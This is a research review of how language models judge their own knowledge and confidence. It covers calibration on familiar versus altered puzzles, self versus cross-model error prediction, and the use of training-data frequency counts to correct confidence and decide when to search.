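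On science and medicine, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was high when the model reliably chose the right option, but also on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong one. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

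Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The researchers held out multiplication by one-digit numbers for testing, but the training questions included addition and subtraction with the same numbers and multiplication with larger ones. The test questions were therefore much closer to the training questions than in science or medicine, where whole subjects such as philosophy or ophthalmology were new.

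The researchers tested every trained model on every set of questions to check whether closeness mattered. The last column of this table is confidence's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a positive number means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
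| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | All three subjects | −0.13 |

Arithmetic itself doesn't explain why confidence followed accuracy there, since models trained on other subjects followed consistency even on arithmetic. Across individual questions, confidence was closer to consistency the farther a question was from the training questions, with a correlation of 0.49. But about 24,000 of the 38,581 test questions were arithmetic, so part of this correlation may reflect the difference between arithmetic and the other subjects.

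Distance here means distance from the fine-tuning data, which the researchers chose. It doesn't measure how often a subject appeared in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show that models assess themselves better on subjects that were common in pretraining.

Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to the judgment of an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar questions. It uses question-side information, as the domain shortcuts in ParaRel do, but that information is about one model's record. Consistency tracking requires information about the model's current answer. The models learned it early in training, and it persisted when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, so the probe wasn't simply reading the final output. Accuracy tracking appeared later in training and was mostly absent in the middle of the network.

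The results support a limited version of the self-assessment hypothesis. A model can learn to report how settled its answer is, and this carries over to new subjects. How settled an answer is depends on the particular model, so it is information about the model, but it doesn't show whether the answer is true. A model that has firmly learned something false will be confident in it, and Yax and colleagues argue that such errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model. They didn't measure how familiar the questions were, so familiarity may be part of what makes an answer settled.

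### Changing the context

Fu and colleagues changed the text before a question and measured the effect on J, the feeling-of-knowing score that runs from 0 (the model judges it can't answer) to 1. They used a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained to make this judgement. The table covers 1,460 trivia questions, and they removed any added text that contained the correct answer.

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
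|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 43.6% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

The difference of 0.490 between related and unrelated words overstates the effect of familiarity, because most of it comes from unrelated words lowering confidence by 0.415. Related words raised confidence by only 0.075, and that increase was justified because accuracy also rose by 7 percentage points.

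Incorrect related sentences are better evidence for a familiarity cue because they raised the score by 0.173 while accuracy fell by about one point. Unrelated words lowered the score sharply, although accuracy rose slightly. In both cases, the score followed how well the surrounding text matched the question rather than the model's chance of answering it correctly.

There are other possible explanations besides recognition. The model may have treated an incorrect sentence as a source and so rated itself able to answer, as a person might after reading a wrong encyclopedia entry. The unrelated words may have disrupted a judgement that the model had learned on questions without added text. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't repeat the experiment on a matched model without the judgement training, so they can't tell whether that training created the sensitivity to context or preserved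 an existing one.

In another experiment, the same researchers held accuracy at zero by sampling 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and keeping only the 1,149 questions that the model got wrong every time. The average J was 0.413 for questions where the most common wrong answer made up at most about a fifth of the sample, and 0.808 where it made up more than about four-fifths. This agrees with what Yax and colleagues found in multiple-choice questions. However, the overall relation was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.24, and only 31 questions were in the top group. This test also used the trained judgement and had no untrained control.

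Reasoning was more useful because it gave the model information about its chance of being right. An earlier test by Fu and colleagues showed only that the model's judgement became more certain as it reasoned, but they later compared the judgement with whether the solution was correct. Across 440 mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.60 from the question alone, 0.67 after half of the reasoning, 0.74 after three-quarters and 0.91 after all of it. The final increase may come partly from seeing the finished answer, which makes the judgement more like a check than a prediction.

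### Changing what the model knows

If a judgement depends on a model's current knowledge, it should change when the model learns new facts. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on facts without training the models' judgement. In a separate run, they trained the judgement after training on the facts.

| Model | Accuracy before and after new facts | AUROC before | AUROC after new facts | AUROC after judgement training too |
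|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20%, 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35%, 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39%, 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53%, 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66%, 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68%, 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74%, 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Accuracy rose in every model, but discrimination fell in six of the seven. This could happen if the models relied on familiarity from pretraining to assess themselves, because the new facts would change their answers but not how familiar the subjects had been. However, only the 3-billion-parameter model's AUROC fell by more than 0.05, and the two smallest models were close to guessing from the start.

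Fine-tuning may also have damaged the judgement in some general way. In another run, ordinary fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on new trivia questions from 67.2% to 54.6%. To limit such damage, Fu and colleagues tried a method that takes the model's own responses, corrects the answers where necessary, and trains the model only on the answers. Accuracy on new questions then held at 67.9%, but AUROC still fell from 0.688 to 0.603, so damage to the model's other knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also inserted 200 facts by editing the weights directly. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, and AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553.

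The recovery after judgement training shows that the models had the information they needed for a better judgement but weren't using it. Even a trained judgement goes out of date. When Fu and colleagues trained a model's judgement after a first round of new facts and left it unchanged for two more rounds, its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.798 to 0.754. The share of wrongly answered questions that it judged answerable rose from 46% to 75%. Retraining the judgement after each round kept its AUROC near 0.80.

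Park and colleagues used invented facts to control for familiarity. They first taught a model facts from FictionalQA, a set of questions about fictional events, and then trained it to judge its own knowledge on real trivia. The training method makes small random changes to a model's weights, gives each variant a score for correct answers and accurate claims about its knowledge, and moves the weights towards the better variants. The researchers measured the result with

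d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model claims to know the answer to questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it does so for questions it gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate to a position on a standard normal curve. A model doesn't raise its score by claiming to know everything, because both rates rise together.

On TriviaQA, the training raised the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT 5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). The model also got better at judging the fictional facts, although the training had not included judgements about them. Familiarity from pretraining can't explain that improvement, since the pretraining data contained nothing about the fictional events. But learning the facts would also have made the names in them familiar. A stricter test would compare facts the model had learned about a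 fictional subject with facts it had failed to learn about the same subject.

### Predicting another model's errors

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned models to predict their own and each other's errors on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The predictor received either the question alone or the question with the answer it had to judge. The table gives AUROCs for the two largest models.

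| Predictor | Predicts the errors of | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

From the question alone, Qwen predicted Llama's errors slightly better than Llama did, and its advantage was much larger when it saw Llama's answers. Qwen can produce more of the correct answers and use them to check Llama's. It may also be worse at judging its own answers because the misconceptions that led to them also affect its judgments.

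Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. They emphasise that, from the question alone, Llama predicted whether its own answers would be correct with 77.6% accuracy, while Qwen predicted this with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama answered 78.3% of the MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate. AUROC is more informative here, and it is consistent with a small advantage for self-prediction. Averaged over the two models, the AUROC from the question alone was 0.755 when a model predicted its own errors and 0.743 when it predicted the other's.

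Two pairs of smaller models also predicted their own errors slightly better, by 0.005 and 0.009 AUROC on average. Differences this small could be noise, because the AUROC of Qwen2.5 7B predicting its own errors was 0.719 in one table and 0.730 in another.

The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B on the records of eight models at once. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than when predictors were trained on one model each. One version was given the question and only the letter of the chosen answer. Removing the name of the model that had answered lowered this version's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of the information that helped predict errors was therefore common to all eight models.

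Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, reply that such comparisons can hide a model-specific signal. They trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B at the end of each question. Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. If a probe on Llama's activations correctly predicts that Llama will get a question right, the same prediction is usually correct for Qwen, even if Qwen's activations contain information specific to Qwen.

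The researchers therefore trained the probes on all questions but also tested them on disputed questions, which one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong. They later added a larger model, Qwen3 32B. The table shows the AUROC of a probe on a model's own activations minus that of the best probe on another model's activations, averaged over layers. MATH is a set of competition problems.

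| Model predicted | All TriviaQA questions | Disputed TriviaQA questions | Disputed MATH questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

On disputed factual questions, each model's own activations predicted its errors best. This advantage held whichever model the probes had to predict, so it can't be explained by one model having better activations overall. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which is consistent with it coming from fact retrieval. In the original comparison of three models, it was statistically significant on all three sets of factual questions. After the researchers added the 32-billion-parameter model, it was weaker and less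 consistent on Mintaka.

Using only disputed questions puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, Qwen fails whenever Llama succeeds, so if Llama's activations correctly indicate that Llama will succeed, a probe that uses this signal to predict Qwen's performance will be wrong. The gap therefore overstates how useful a model's own activations are, but it still implies that they contain some model-specific signal.

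That signal is weak. The published figures imply that on disputed TriviaQA questions, a model's own probe had an AUROC of about 0.49 to 0.57 averaged over layers, and 0.53 to 0.61 at the best layer. Someone deciding which answers to check would gain little from the probe on such questions.

In mathematics, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage, even on disputed problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's structure determines its difficulty for all models. Another possible reason is that the probes read the activations before the model began its solution. The results on looped models and on Qwen's reasoning suggest that useful information about a solution develops as the model writes it.

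To find out how much the probes relied on the words of a question, the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. Probes on the target model's activations for these lists still predicted whether the model would answer the original question correctly. They kept 54% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. The names and nouns don't specify which fact a question asks for, so much of the signal on factual questions comes from recognising the subject. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, probes on the lists did no better than chance.

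The model-specific signal could itself be a form of familiarity. A footballer's name may appear a thousand times in Llama's training text and only ten times in Qwen's. Llama's activations would then predict Llama's success on questions about that player better than Qwen's activations could, even if neither model had checked for the particular fact. The experiment by Ashuach and colleagues is evidence that a subject's general fame doesn't explain the whole signal, but it doesn't separate self-assessment from a model's own familiarity with a name.

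## Confidence on familiar-looking problems that have been changed

Researchers can also use famous puzzles to separate familiarity from competence. Changing one number keeps the wording familiar but may make the well-known answer wrong, as with Reder and Ritter's switched arithmetic problems.

### A famous puzzle with one number changed

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Could they all end up the same colour?

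Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, with a difference of 0. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 can't bring any of them to 0, so the chameleons can never all be one colour.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, changed the number of purple chameleons to 15. The answer is now yes, and finding it takes almost no mathematics, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. The researchers call such a trivial version an "unpuzzle". They also reworded it to be about 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans who switch teams when they meet. The logic is the same, but the wording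 no longer resembles the famous puzzle.

A model that recognises the chameleon puzzle and repeats the known solution will get the unpuzzle wrong, but that error alone doesn't establish how the model's confidence changes.

| Version | Accuracy if the model repeats the known solution | Confidence if it follows familiarity | Confidence if it follows competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chameleons | High | High | High |
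| Changed chameleons | Low | High | Low |
| Football fans | Higher than for the changed chameleons | Lower than for either chameleon version | Higher than for the changed chameleons |

A model could repeat the known solution and still have low confidence in it, perhaps because the solution doesn't fit the new number well. Low accuracy on changed puzzles therefore doesn't show that confidence is too high.

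### How much accuracy falls

Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with as few edits as possible. All ten models they tested did worse on the trivial versions. Accuracy fell from 75% to 20% for GPT-4o, from 87% to 60% for o1, and from 88% to 74% for o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. For the 64 puzzles with short, easily checked answers, they also tested the trivial version rewritten in a new setting.

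| Model | Original | Changed | Changed, in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The last two columns are the most useful to compare because the logic is the same in both. Every model did better in the new setting, by 11 points on average, so the familiar wording probably hurt performance somewhat. Two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the new versions, which the researchers then checked and edited. Part of the gain, however, may have come from these versions being clearer than the hand-edited puzzles. For o3, the gain of 5 points amounts to about three problems.

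The models' written solutions give more direct evidence of memory. For each of the eight models whose reasoning the researchers could read, between 14 and 40 of the 97 solutions to unpuzzles were wrong and nearly identical to the original puzzle's solution. Correct answers could also reuse the original's reasoning. On the changed chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the original's argument about multiples of 3 and never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. That argument can rule out an outcome but can't prove that one is possible.

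Models may detect the change but treat it as a typing error and solve the usual problem. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with RoR-Bench, which has 158 pairs of short Chinese text problems. One original problem asks when two cars 300 km apart will meet if they drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. In the changed version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Across 25 models and settings, scores averaged 52 points lower on the changed problems.

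The researchers then told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and to take the wording literally. The models still scored 47 points lower on the changed problems than on the originals, so mistaking the changes for typing errors explains little of the average gap. It may explain more for o1, whose score on changed problems rose from 30% to 41% with this instruction. Part of the gap may also have little to do with famous wording, because 32 of the changed problems have no solution and many models recognised fewer than 10% of such cases. A model that treats every question as answerable would also fail on unfamiliar problems that have no solution.

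Changes that make a problem harder are less informative. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two new versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. One version, usually with different numbers, could be solved by the original method. The other looked just as similar to the original but needed a different, harder method.

| Model | Original | Same method works | Different method needed |
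|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% |

The fall in the last column reflects both misleading familiarity and greater difficulty. To separate the two, the researchers read 20 errors from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memory, because the model had kept the original problem's assumptions or methods. The percentages are rough because the samples are small, but most of the errors seem to have had other causes.

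The same study contains a clearer sign that a model had seen the original problems. These come from a collection split into a part for training models and a part for testing them. MetaMath 13B, an open model built for mathematics, solved 32% of the problems from the training part but only 7% after changes that left the method the same. On problems from the test part, it went from 5% to 8%. The changes lowered its accuracy only on problems whose originals it had probably seen. The strongest models showed little or no such pattern.

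Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Alice in Wonderland* that small changes could have large effects, though they didn't start from a famous puzzle. They told models how many sisters and brothers Alice has, and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Models did well when asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer, so their difficulty was with the particular question rather than with adding the numbers or understanding the family.

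The 2025 scores are for models released by that spring, and they are a poor guide to current ones. Newer models were already doing better at the time. On the 64 puzzles with short answers, o3 scored slightly higher on the changed versions than on the originals, but across all 97 puzzles it still scored 13 points lower on the changed versions.

### Whether confidence stays high

None of these studies recorded a model's confidence on both the original and changed versions of a problem, and there is little direct evidence on how the two compare. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model became more overconfident. On RoR-Bench, for example, o1 scored 86% on the original problems and 30% on the changed ones. If its average confidence was 90% on both, its overconfidence rose from 4 points to 60. If its average confidence fell to 30% on the changed problems, it wasn't overconfident on them overall.

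Descriptions of failures on altered problems often use the word "confidently". *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) describes models as confidently repeating memorised solutions when given 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, but the study measured accuracy and reasoning errors rather than confidence. Nezhurina and colleagues report an overconfident tone in wrong answers. Models write most explanations in an assured tone, including correct ones, so tone alone is weak evidence of whether a model would give a wrong answer a lower probability.

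Output consistency is better evidence. Nezhurina and colleagues asked each model each version of the question at least 30 times. When accuracy was low, the answers tended to concentrate on a wrong number, so a majority vote would have chosen it. By this measure the models were often confident and wrong. But there was no equally hard question in unfamiliar wording for comparison, so the result can't show that familiarity made the wrong answers more consistent.

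One problem in MATH-Perturb shows that a remembered solution doesn't always produce consistent answers. Ten people sit around a table, three of them give presentations in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the second presenter sits next to both of the others. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose the three in order. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, with the neighbours in either order, so 20 of those ways qualify and the probability is 1/36. In the original problem, the order didn't matter and the answer was 1/12. Huang and colleagues gave the new problem to Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times. It was right in half the attempts, and they attributed about three of the ten errors to memorization. Sampling several answers would have shown that the model was unsure.

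Some evidence links memorisation to overconfidence without using altered puzzles. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), whose experiments include Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, compared a normally fine-tuned model with one that had memorised too much of its fine-tuning data. The expected calibration error was 0.145 for the normal model and 0.204 for the over-memorised one, which gave most of its answers with over 90% confidence. This makes it more plausible that a model would be highly confident when it gives a memorised solution. However, repeating a small set of examples in fine-tuning may affect confidence differently from repeating a puzzle many times in pretraining.

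Changing the wording while keeping the answer the same could help to detect recited solutions. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, rewrote competition mathematics problems in seven ways, for instance by reordering the premises or translating them into Chinese. They then calculated how often a model's answers agreed:

PC = (pairs of matching answers) / (all pairs of answers)

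Qwen3 8B answered one problem correctly in its original form. On the seven rewritten versions, it gave the correct answer twice, the same wrong answer three times, and two answers that the researchers couldn't read. Of the 21 possible pairs of answers, one pair of correct answers and three pairs of wrong answers match, so PC is 4/21, or 0.19. PC is low partly because of formatting, since an unreadable answer counts as a disagreement with every other answer. Among the five readable answers, 4 of 10 pairs match.

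On two sets of problems, disagreement between the answers had rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.53 with the share of other models that failed the problem. The average uncertainty of the model's tokens had correlations of only 0.26 and 0.24 with that share. Disagreement also gave some warning that a problem was hard when the model's original answer was right, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.42.

If a model recites a solution because it recognises the wording, rewriting the problem should make that answer less stable. The improvement in Malek's new settings also suggests this. But Bao and colleagues didn't use changed versions of famous puzzles, so we don't know whether the method would catch confident errors on them. A direct test would be to ask a model for its confidence in its answers to the original chameleon puzzle, the changed one and the football version, and compare that confidence with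 its accuracy on each.

### Forecasts made before a task

Surface resemblance could matter most when a model predicts whether it will solve a problem before trying the familiar method. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to make such predictions for 1,140 Python programming tasks. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers turned reasoning off because a reasoning model might otherwise solve the task before making its prediction.

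Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve (AUROC above 0.5). More capable models weren't generally better at these predictions, but among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with capability and AUROC appeared to improve.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and it could decline any contract. Each model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

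A model can discriminate perfectly between tasks it can and can't solve and still make no profit here. Suppose it gives a 90% chance to every task it can solve and 60% to every task it can't. Its AUROC is 1, but it expects to profit from every contract, so it accepts them all and earns nothing. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. After seeing its own failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although its AUROC didn't. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned about nothing.

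The study didn't measure how familiar the tasks were, so this overconfidence may be unrelated to recognition. The study does show that models can keep predicting success when the record they are given shows that half the attempts failed.

Models' stated confidence also seems to respond less to difficulty than people's does. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on science questions at high-school, college and expert level. The models' confidence changed less with difficulty than that of people in a 2008 experiment, though the comparison is loose because the people answered different questions. Even without that comparison, Llama's and Claude's confidence was clearly too flat, because it hardly varied with their accuracy.

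The researchers gave the models ten questions at a time. In one condition, the models answered the questions and estimated how many they had got right. In another, they only estimated how many they could answer, and gave their answers in a separate conversation. The table gives the calibration error for expert questions (averaged over physics, chemistry and biology) and for college biology questions, about 90% of which the models got right.

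| Model | Expert, together | Expert, separately | College biology, together | College biology, separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 38.6 points | 16.8 points | 5.0 points | 17.1 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 50.2 points | 16.1 points | 7.9 points | 17.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 points | 15.7 points | 5.0 points | 3.6 points |

On hard questions, forecasts made from the question alone were much better, whereas one might expect them to be the worst if familiar wording were the main cause of overconfidence. For Llama and Claude, however, the improvement seems to come from lower confidence overall, which made calibration worse on an easy subject. Only GPT-4o's estimates became clearly more sensitive to difficulty.

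Other changes in wording affected confidence. When Xu and colleagues told the models to answer as an expert or as a layman, the models' confidence rose or fell, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

A task's general subject is also a weak basis for predicting how well a model will do. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models rated their own skill from a description of a prediction task, but these ratings did not reliably predict their success. Performance varied greatly even between tasks built from the same dataset, so correctly recognising a subject as familiar would have been little help in predicting performance.

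A model's rating of the effort a task needs may help predict its failures. In *Beyond Confidence*, adding this rating to stated confidence improved the prediction of failures more than adding any other self-rating did. But a model might rate the effort for an unpuzzle too high, because the text resembles that of a hard problem. Similarly, familiarity might not always raise confidence, since a model may have learned that a famous puzzle is known for catching people out.

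### Whether reasoning first helps

Reasoning can help a model discover that a familiar method doesn't fit, but in early 2025 it didn't do so reliably. On RoR-Bench, turning on reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the original problems from 77% to 80% but lowered its score on the changed ones from 27% to 25%. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 points on the original problems and 2 on the changed ones. In Malek's tests, reasoning models generally did better on unpuzzles than non-reasoning models, but most of those comparisons are between models that also differ in many other ways.

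The evidence on how longer reasoning affects confidence is mixed. Fu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B became better at distinguishing its correct solutions from incorrect ones as it wrote more of its reasoning. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked only at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence in the wrong answers, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini between low and high reasoning and by 2 points for a Claude model. But the analysis leaves out the questions the models got right. Confidence may have risen more on those, so the models could still have become better at separating right from wrong answers.

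Reasoning seems not to have changed the influence of fame on confidence when the questions were about facts. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Claude's confidence correlated at 0.38 with the fame of the question's subject when it answered directly and at 0.39 when it reasoned first. The correlation between confidence and whether Claude knew the fact also barely changed, from 0.39 to 0.40. This result may not carry over to puzzles, because recalling a fact offers fewer steps to check than solving a puzzle does.

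Barkan and colleagues gave ten models long programming tasks that involved fixing faults in real software, and asked them to forecast their chance of success again after every action. Only four models were significantly better at judging their success at the end than at the beginning, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

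Working on a problem should improve a model's confidence estimate when the work can reveal a mistake, such as a step that contradicts the question or a program that fails its test. When a model elaborates a remembered solution that doesn't fit the changed problem, the extra text may only make the wrong answer look better supported. This would explain why reasoning sometimes corrects confidence and sometimes inflates it, though none of these studies tested the explanation on altered puzzles.

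### Models that underestimate themselves

The newest models may have the opposite problem when they judge their general ability. In quick experiments for *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models to estimate their own capabilities, including their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Yet its estimate of its own score was similar to the estimate that Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smallest tier of models, gave for itself.

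The models also didn't know which version they were. Their estimates barely changed when they could search the web and write programs to test themselves. The small change came mostly from working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must be later models, rather than from seeing what they could do.

Variengien suggests that models base their view of themselves on pretraining text about the abilities and failures of earlier models. Pretraining data contains little about a new model itself, because most text about it is written after its release. If so, exposure would also affect confidence by leading a model to judge itself by its better-documented predecessors.

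A model can underestimate its general ability and still be overconfident on a particular problem. For example, a model that rated itself no better than one from 2025 could still give itself a 95% chance of solving the changed chameleon puzzle, because the puzzle looks like one that any model can solve. Variengien's explanation predicts underconfidence mainly on tasks that earlier models were known to fail. The experiments collected overall estimates, so they don't test this prediction.

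In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) provide more systematic evidence that models describe AI in general when asked about themselves. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with and without reasoning. Each model predicted how often it would do certain things, such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.24 on average. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour at least as well, with an average correlation of 0.28. The leading models' descriptions of themselves weren't detectably more accurate than the smaller models'.

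One of the nine tests was about ability, and its two correlations were 0.43 and 0.40. Their closeness is weaker evidence here, because only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. Tests on which the models behaved differently from one another provide stronger evidence, but even those can't show where the general picture comes from. It could come from text about earlier models, as Variengien suggests, or from later training that teaches a model how an assistant should describe itself.

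## Using frequency to correct confidence and decide when to look things up

A model may be too confident in its answers about Newton because his name is familiar, but a program outside the model can count how often the name and the fact each appear in the training text. If the text never mentions Newton's grandmother alongside the year the model gave, that is good reason to distrust the answer.

### Correcting confidence with counts

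Ni and colleagues tested such a correction on the same questions about films, songs and basketball players that they had used to relate confidence to popularity. They gave a small neural network four numbers for each answer: the model's token-probability confidence, the popularity of the question's subject, the popularity of the model's answer, and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. They trained the network on half of the questions to predict whether an answer was right, and tested it on the other half. To predict from a single number, they used a cut-off instead of the network. The table gives averages over Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and GPT-3.5.

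| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 78.4% |
| Co-occurrence | 79.9% |
| Token probability and subject's popularity | 79.2% |
| Token probability and answer's popularity | 79.7% |
| Token probability and co-occurrence | 83.0% |
| All four numbers | 83.7% |
| All four, using the model's own estimates of the counts | 80.3% |

Using all four numbers improved the predictions by an average of 5.24 percentage points over token probability. The gain averaged 7.1 points for the two small open models but only 1.6 for GPT-3.5.

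Co-occurrence helped most because the models' wrong answers seldom appeared with the subject. For example, Llama 3 named Coline Serreau as the director of *Itinéraire d'un enfant gâté* with 95% confidence, but only one article mentioned both, and the network correctly rejected the answer. However, it wrongly rejected Rob Epstein as the director of *The Celluloid Closet* because no article in the count mentioned both him and the film.

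Counting these articles is partly a way of looking up the answer, since a Wikipedia article about a film usually names its director. This makes the method useful, but the gain doesn't show how much of the models' overconfidence came from familiarity.

For the version without counts, the researchers asked each model to rate from 1 to 10 how familiar it was with the subject, its answer and the relationship between them. These ratings gave about a third of the gain from real counts. Showing the models examples of ratings didn't help.

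Counting how often phrases occur works less well than checking whether they occur together. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the open RedPajama models. The frequency of a question's phrases predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6, and very common answers were often wrong. Adding phrase counts to token probability raised the best accuracy in predicting errors from 77.6% to 78.1% on TriviaQA. The gain was larger on Natural Questions, but those results varied greatly between runs.

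### Searching when a subject is rare

Counts can also determine when a model should search for information before answering. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues had models search Wikipedia only when the page views for a question's subject fell below a threshold. They chose a separate threshold for each kind of fact, using questions set aside for this purpose.

Searching for every question can cause errors, because a model may rely on an unhelpful passage. On PopQA, GPT-3 answered 24% of questions correctly both with and without a retrieved passage, 17% only with it and 10% only without it. Always searching therefore raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but searching only when it helped would have raised it to 51%. For the questions GPT-3 answered correctly only without a passage, just 14% of the retrieved passages contained the answer, compared with 42% across all questions.

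Using popularity thresholds and background passages it wrote itself, GPT-3 reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method without thresholds. The thresholds also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. Small models gained little from them, because they knew so few of the answers that searching was nearly always better.

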